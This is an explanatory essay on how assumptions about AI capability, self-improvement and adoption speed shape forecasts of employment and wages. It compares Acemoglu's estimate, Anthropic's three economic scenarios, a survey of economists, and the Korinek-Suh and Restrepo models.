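Hiring will also take time to respond. Many large employers choose graduates months before they start work, so a company that tried a new agent in October 2026 might not change its intake until the following summer. If the new agents reduce the need for skilled workers, job advertisements and graduate places will probably fall before total employment does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their payroll indicators every month, so if the gap suddenly widens or spreads to workers in their thirties, the change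 should be visible there long before it appears in the national totals.

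## How beliefs about self-improvement change job forecasts

Employment data cover the past, so anyone forecasting jobs has to make assumptions about how capable AI will become, which tasks it can take over and how quickly employers will use it. A belief in rapid self-improvement mainly affects the first assumption, so its effect on the forecast depends heavily on the other two.

### Faster research without faster everything else

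Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities in their model. Better software improves both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so AI research could accelerate even if AI got no better at running a hospital.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on the pass-through, which is how much they improve when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. If the pass-through is constant, capabilities accelerate whenever software progress does. If it shrinks, they accelerate only if software progress speeds up enough to more than offset the decline.

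Suppose that each doubling of efficiency makes software progress 15 percent faster but cuts the pass-through to broad capabilities by 30 percent. After each doubling, broad capabilities then improve at about 0.8 times their previous rate (1.15 × 0.7). After ten doublings, software is improving four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are improving at about a ninth of their original rate. If the pass-through fell by only 10 percent each time, broad capabilities would be improving 1.4 times as fast after ten doublings as at the start.

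A lack of data could limit how much AI self-improvement carries over to other work. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might surpass human researchers at improving algorithms while still lacking the data to learn most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They admit that their division between the two is too sharp, since fast progress on easily checked tasks would include much of programming and mathematics. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would quickly improve its broad capabilities.

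Nobody has measured the pass-through well. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a nearly constant rate as training compute has multiplied, so Cunningham and colleagues guess that the pass-through to capabilities in general is roughly constant. But most of the index's benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so the index could keep rising steadily while progress on messier work fell behind.

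### How much sooner would jobs go?

Suppose that AI is five years away from being able to do a certain job at the old pace of progress. An explosion makes part of the remaining work go ten times faster, and p is that part's share of the five years. The rest, such as collecting data from real workplaces, takes as long as before. Employers then need L years to adopt the system. The time until AI displaces workers is:

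5 × (1 − 0.9p) + L

| Share of the path sped up (p) | Years to adopt (L) | Years until displacement without an explosion | Years until displacement with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 8 | 13 | 10.75 |
| 100 percent | 8 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

A dramatic explosion shortens the time to displacement by about a sixth in the first row and by three-quarters in the last. Even if the explosion sped up half of the path a hundredfold instead of tenfold, displacement in the first row would come less than three months earlier.

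The time an explosion would save also depends on how far away the ability is. If the ability were 20 years away and an explosion cut half of that time to one year, it would save nine years. If AI could already do the job, an explosion would save nothing. So people who think AI will soon be able to do most office work anyway should worry less about whether an explosion happens and more about how quickly employers adopt AI.

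In reality the stages overlap, because employers can reorganise while AI is still improving. An explosion could also shorten L if very capable agents install themselves and train the staff, or lengthen it if alarmed governments restrict those agents.

Adoption can affect research too. When more customers pay for AI, its developers can buy more chips, so slow adoption could weaken an intelligence explosion that needs more hardware. The effect might be delayed, since AI companies still rely heavily on outside investment. Local opposition to data centres can also limit the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

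### Acemoglu's small gains

The best-known sceptical forecast, published by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, leaves little room for either rapid progress or rapid adoption. Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the US economy and that companies could profitably automate about 23 percent of this within ten years. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on each, productivity rises by:

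0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the corresponding GDP gain at about 1.25 percent in total.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year and another of 0.5 to 1.3. The multiplication is reasonable, but its inputs are based on the AI of 2024. Either an intelligence explosion or ten years of ordinary progress could make all of those inputs too low.

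### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reported on Anthropic research that outlined radically different paths for the economy over the next four years. The original paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), presents these paths as illustrations and attaches no probabilities to them. It divides American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of employment) and all others, and assumes that AI directly affects only the cognitive group.

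| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
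| Cognitive employment, since mid-2026 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

A calculation like Acemoglu's explains most of the differences in productivity between the scenarios. It multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the share of that work done with AI, the gain (as a logarithm) and labour's 60 percent share of income. The results are increases of about 0.7, 3 and 14 percent, close to those of the full model. Because the inputs are multiplied, extreme capability has much less effect without fast adoption. Extreme capabilities with the modest scenario's adoption raise productivity by about 5 percent, while modest capabilities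 with extreme adoption raise it by about 2 percent.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version of the research for general readers, suggests that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. Korinek and colleagues choose AI's 2030 capabilities as an input and work out the consequences, without modeling self-improvement. AI does speed up research within the model, but this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work. More than one economist who reviewed a draft thought this figure might be too low, and some regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

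Even in the extreme scenario, AI would replace well under half of skilled workers by 2030. The disruption would still be historic, with about 18 percent of cognitive workers unemployed and overall unemployment within the 10 to 20 percent range that Amodei warned of.

The forecast of job losses depends heavily on how quickly wages fall. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual cognitive wages and the market-clearing level closes each year. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive employment would fall by only 1.3 percent, but cognitive wages would end up 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would end up 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. A forecaster who looked only at employment could therefore miss most of the damage if wages adjusted immediately.

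### Why speed matters

An intelligence explosion could cause more unemployment than slower AI progress, even if it displaced no more workers in the end, because retirement would absorb fewer of the job losses. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an occupation could shrink by 22 percent in ten years through retirement alone. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by about as much in three and a half years, so most of the people affected have to find other work.

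Many displaced office workers would have to change occupation, which is difficult. In American data from 2010 to 2019, only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who found work did so outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that moving gets harder when many people try at once. They also leave out advances in robotics. If robots could do the work of electricians and carers, displaced office workers would have fewer places to go, and wages in those jobs might not rise by a third.

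Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and cognitive employment down 4.2 percent. But about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

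### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues tested how much beliefs about AI progress affect economic forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Participants first forecast what they expected to happen to the US economy, then what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

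In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, at least as cheaply and reliably as people do the work today. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecasts for such a world were surprisingly mild:

| US economy | Economists' overall forecast for 2050 | Economists' forecast for 2050 after rapid AI progress | AI experts' forecast for 2050 after rapid AI progress |
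|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Unemployment | 5 percent | 6 percent | 8 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 50 percent | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Median household income | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if progress was rapid, and to 59 percent if it was slow. Together with the unemployment forecasts, this implies that about 8 percent fewer people would be in work with rapid progress than with slow progress. Karger and colleagues put the loss due to AI at roughly 10 million jobs. White-collar jobs would make up about 20 percent of the labour force, roughly the same as now.

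In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, to shortages of energy and chips, and to the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed country. These are good reasons to expect small effects by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, after employers have had twenty years to adopt AI that is as cheap and reliable as their staff. The economists were also unsure, with a median 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

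Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-term economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do, and less from how soon they expected it to arrive. Settling whether an intelligence explosion will happen would therefore leave much of the disagreement about jobs unresolved. However, the survey's rapid scenario does not cover what happens if AI keeps accelerating after 2030, so the survey may understate how much an explosion would change some forecasts.

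The survey is also already somewhat dated. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, the best models had a 50 percent time horizon of about a week on METR's tests. AI had therefore probably passed the slow scenario for software about four years early, although progress in other areas, such as household robots, could still be slow.

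### Why wages can rise and then fall

Automation can raise wages for years and then lower them sharply. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and machines that can do the work of 300 people, but only on tasks AI has learned. Each product takes ten days of work, one on each of ten tasks. If workers compete for jobs, the daily wage is what one extra worker would add to daily output.

| Tasks that AI can do | Products made per day | Daily wage, in products |
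|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.10 |
| All 10 | 40 | 0.10 |

When AI can do seven tasks, there are more than enough machines, and output depends on how quickly people can do the other three. An extra worker therefore adds a third of a product a day. When AI can do eight tasks, the machines are all busy, and some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do. An extra worker then adds no more than an extra machine does, and the wage falls back to its starting level, although the economy produces four times as much.

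With more machines, the wage would fall later. If there were enough machines to do the work of 600 people, the wage would rise to 0.50 when AI could do eight tasks. But once AI could do all ten, extra machines would raise output but not the wage. Real economies would adjust more smoothly, because customers and companies can vary the mix of tasks.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this race between automation and capital accumulation in a 2024 paper. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. They compared gradual automation with scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the scenario that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* adapts from this work, wages collapse when AI can do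 everything, while economic growth rises from about 2 to 18 percent a year.

A software explosion could push wages in either direction. AI would learn new tasks sooner, which would make wages fall sooner, but more efficient software would also let each chip do more work, which would delay the fall. Average wages in Anthropic's extreme scenario also depend on the supply of capital. They are 30 percent higher than without AI if investors can supply unlimited capital at the usual return, but 9 percent lower if the supply responds weakly to higher returns.

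Improving AI research may also matter less for the economy than automating production. The review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* concludes that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up that increase but might not be enough to cause it.

### If AI could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the long run, when AI can do every kind of work given enough compute. Some work, which might include producing energy and advancing science, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. The rest, which might include hospitality and the arts, is supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because compute is more valuable elsewhere.

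Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that AI will not automate most human work. The argument is only partly reassuring, because in Restrepo's model nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with compute, so wages stop growing with the economy. Average wages remain higher than before AI could do everything, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take years. Copying the work of eight billion people would take between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27 calculations a second, and Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips recently has, it would match human work in about 7.5 to 13 years. Labour's share could then be at most half. If software also became three times as efficient every year, it would take four to seven years.

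A narrow explosion would affect some workers much more than others. If AI became equally more efficient at every job, wages in this model would not change, because compute would become more valuable in all its uses. Workers lose when AI improves faster at their own job than at others. An explosion confined to programming and mathematics would therefore lower programmers' pay relative to carers' pay.

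### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast | AI capability | Work that AI could affect | Adoption | Employment and wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Close to that of 2024 | About 20 percent | About a quarter of that work in ten years | Labour's share of income falls, with no forecast of mass job loss |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Slow improvement to 2030 | 20 percent | A fifth of that work by 2030 | Cognitive jobs down 0.5 percent, and wages slightly up |
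| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Very fast improvement, probably through self-improvement | 50 percent | Three-fifths of that work by 2030 | Cognitive jobs down 21.5 percent and cognitive wages down 11.5 percent |
| Economists in the survey, rapid progress | Better than people at most tasks by 2030 | Most tasks | AI assists 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050 | Unemployment of 6 percent in 2050, with fewer adults in the labour force |
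| AI experts in the survey, rapid progress | Better than people at most tasks by 2030 | Most tasks | AI assists 60 percent of working hours in 2050 | Unemployment of 8 percent in 2050 |
| Korinek and Suh | Able to do everything in 5 or 20 years | All tasks | As fast as capital allows | Wages can rise at first, then collapse |
| Restrepo | Able to do everything eventually | All tasks, though some are not worth automating | As fast as compute allows | People can keep working, but wages stop growing with the economy |

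The forecasts cover different periods, so some of them could be right together. Employment might follow the modest scenario until 2030, and wages might collapse twenty years later. The surveyed economists' forecast conflicts more directly with the extreme scenario, because both describe 2030 with highly capable AI. The economists expected 6 percent unemployment, compared with about 12 percent in the extreme scenario. Adoption explains little of the difference, because the economists expected AI to assist 24 percent of working hours, and in the extreme scenario people or companies use AI for 30 percent of all work. But the scenario also assumes that nine-tenths of AI use replaces the worker, that AI creates no new tasks for people, and that displaced workers find it very hard to change occupation.

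### What would tell the forecasts apart

Anthropic's scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The most useful early measure is the share of all work that people do with AI. Korinek and colleagues put that share at about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. On their growth curves, it would reach about 2 percent by January 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Existing surveys count users or firms more often than tasks, so telling the scenarios apart would require better data.

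Other observations would help to show which assumptions are wrong:

- **Pass-through.** If progress in programming and mathematics speeds up while agents improve no faster at freelance projects or other work that people have to judge, the explosion is narrow. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek lists rapid progress in sciences other than AI as a symptom of a broader take-off.
- **Relative wages.** If AI is displacing office workers, pay should rise faster in occupations that AI cannot do. An ordinary recession would hold down pay in both.
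- **Labour's share of income.** It falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario but hardly changes in the modest one. A large fall during a boom would point to automation.
- **The price of compute.** If pay in an occupation starts to follow the cost of having AI do the same work, people there are competing directly with machines, as Restrepo predicts.
- **Time out of work.** If displaced professionals take much longer than usual to find jobs, even a moderate amount of automation could cause high unemployment.

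None of these observations would prove that AI was improving itself. If AI were doing 7 percent of all work by January 2028 but its developers reported no further acceleration in research, ordinary progress and quick adoption would be enough to explain that share.
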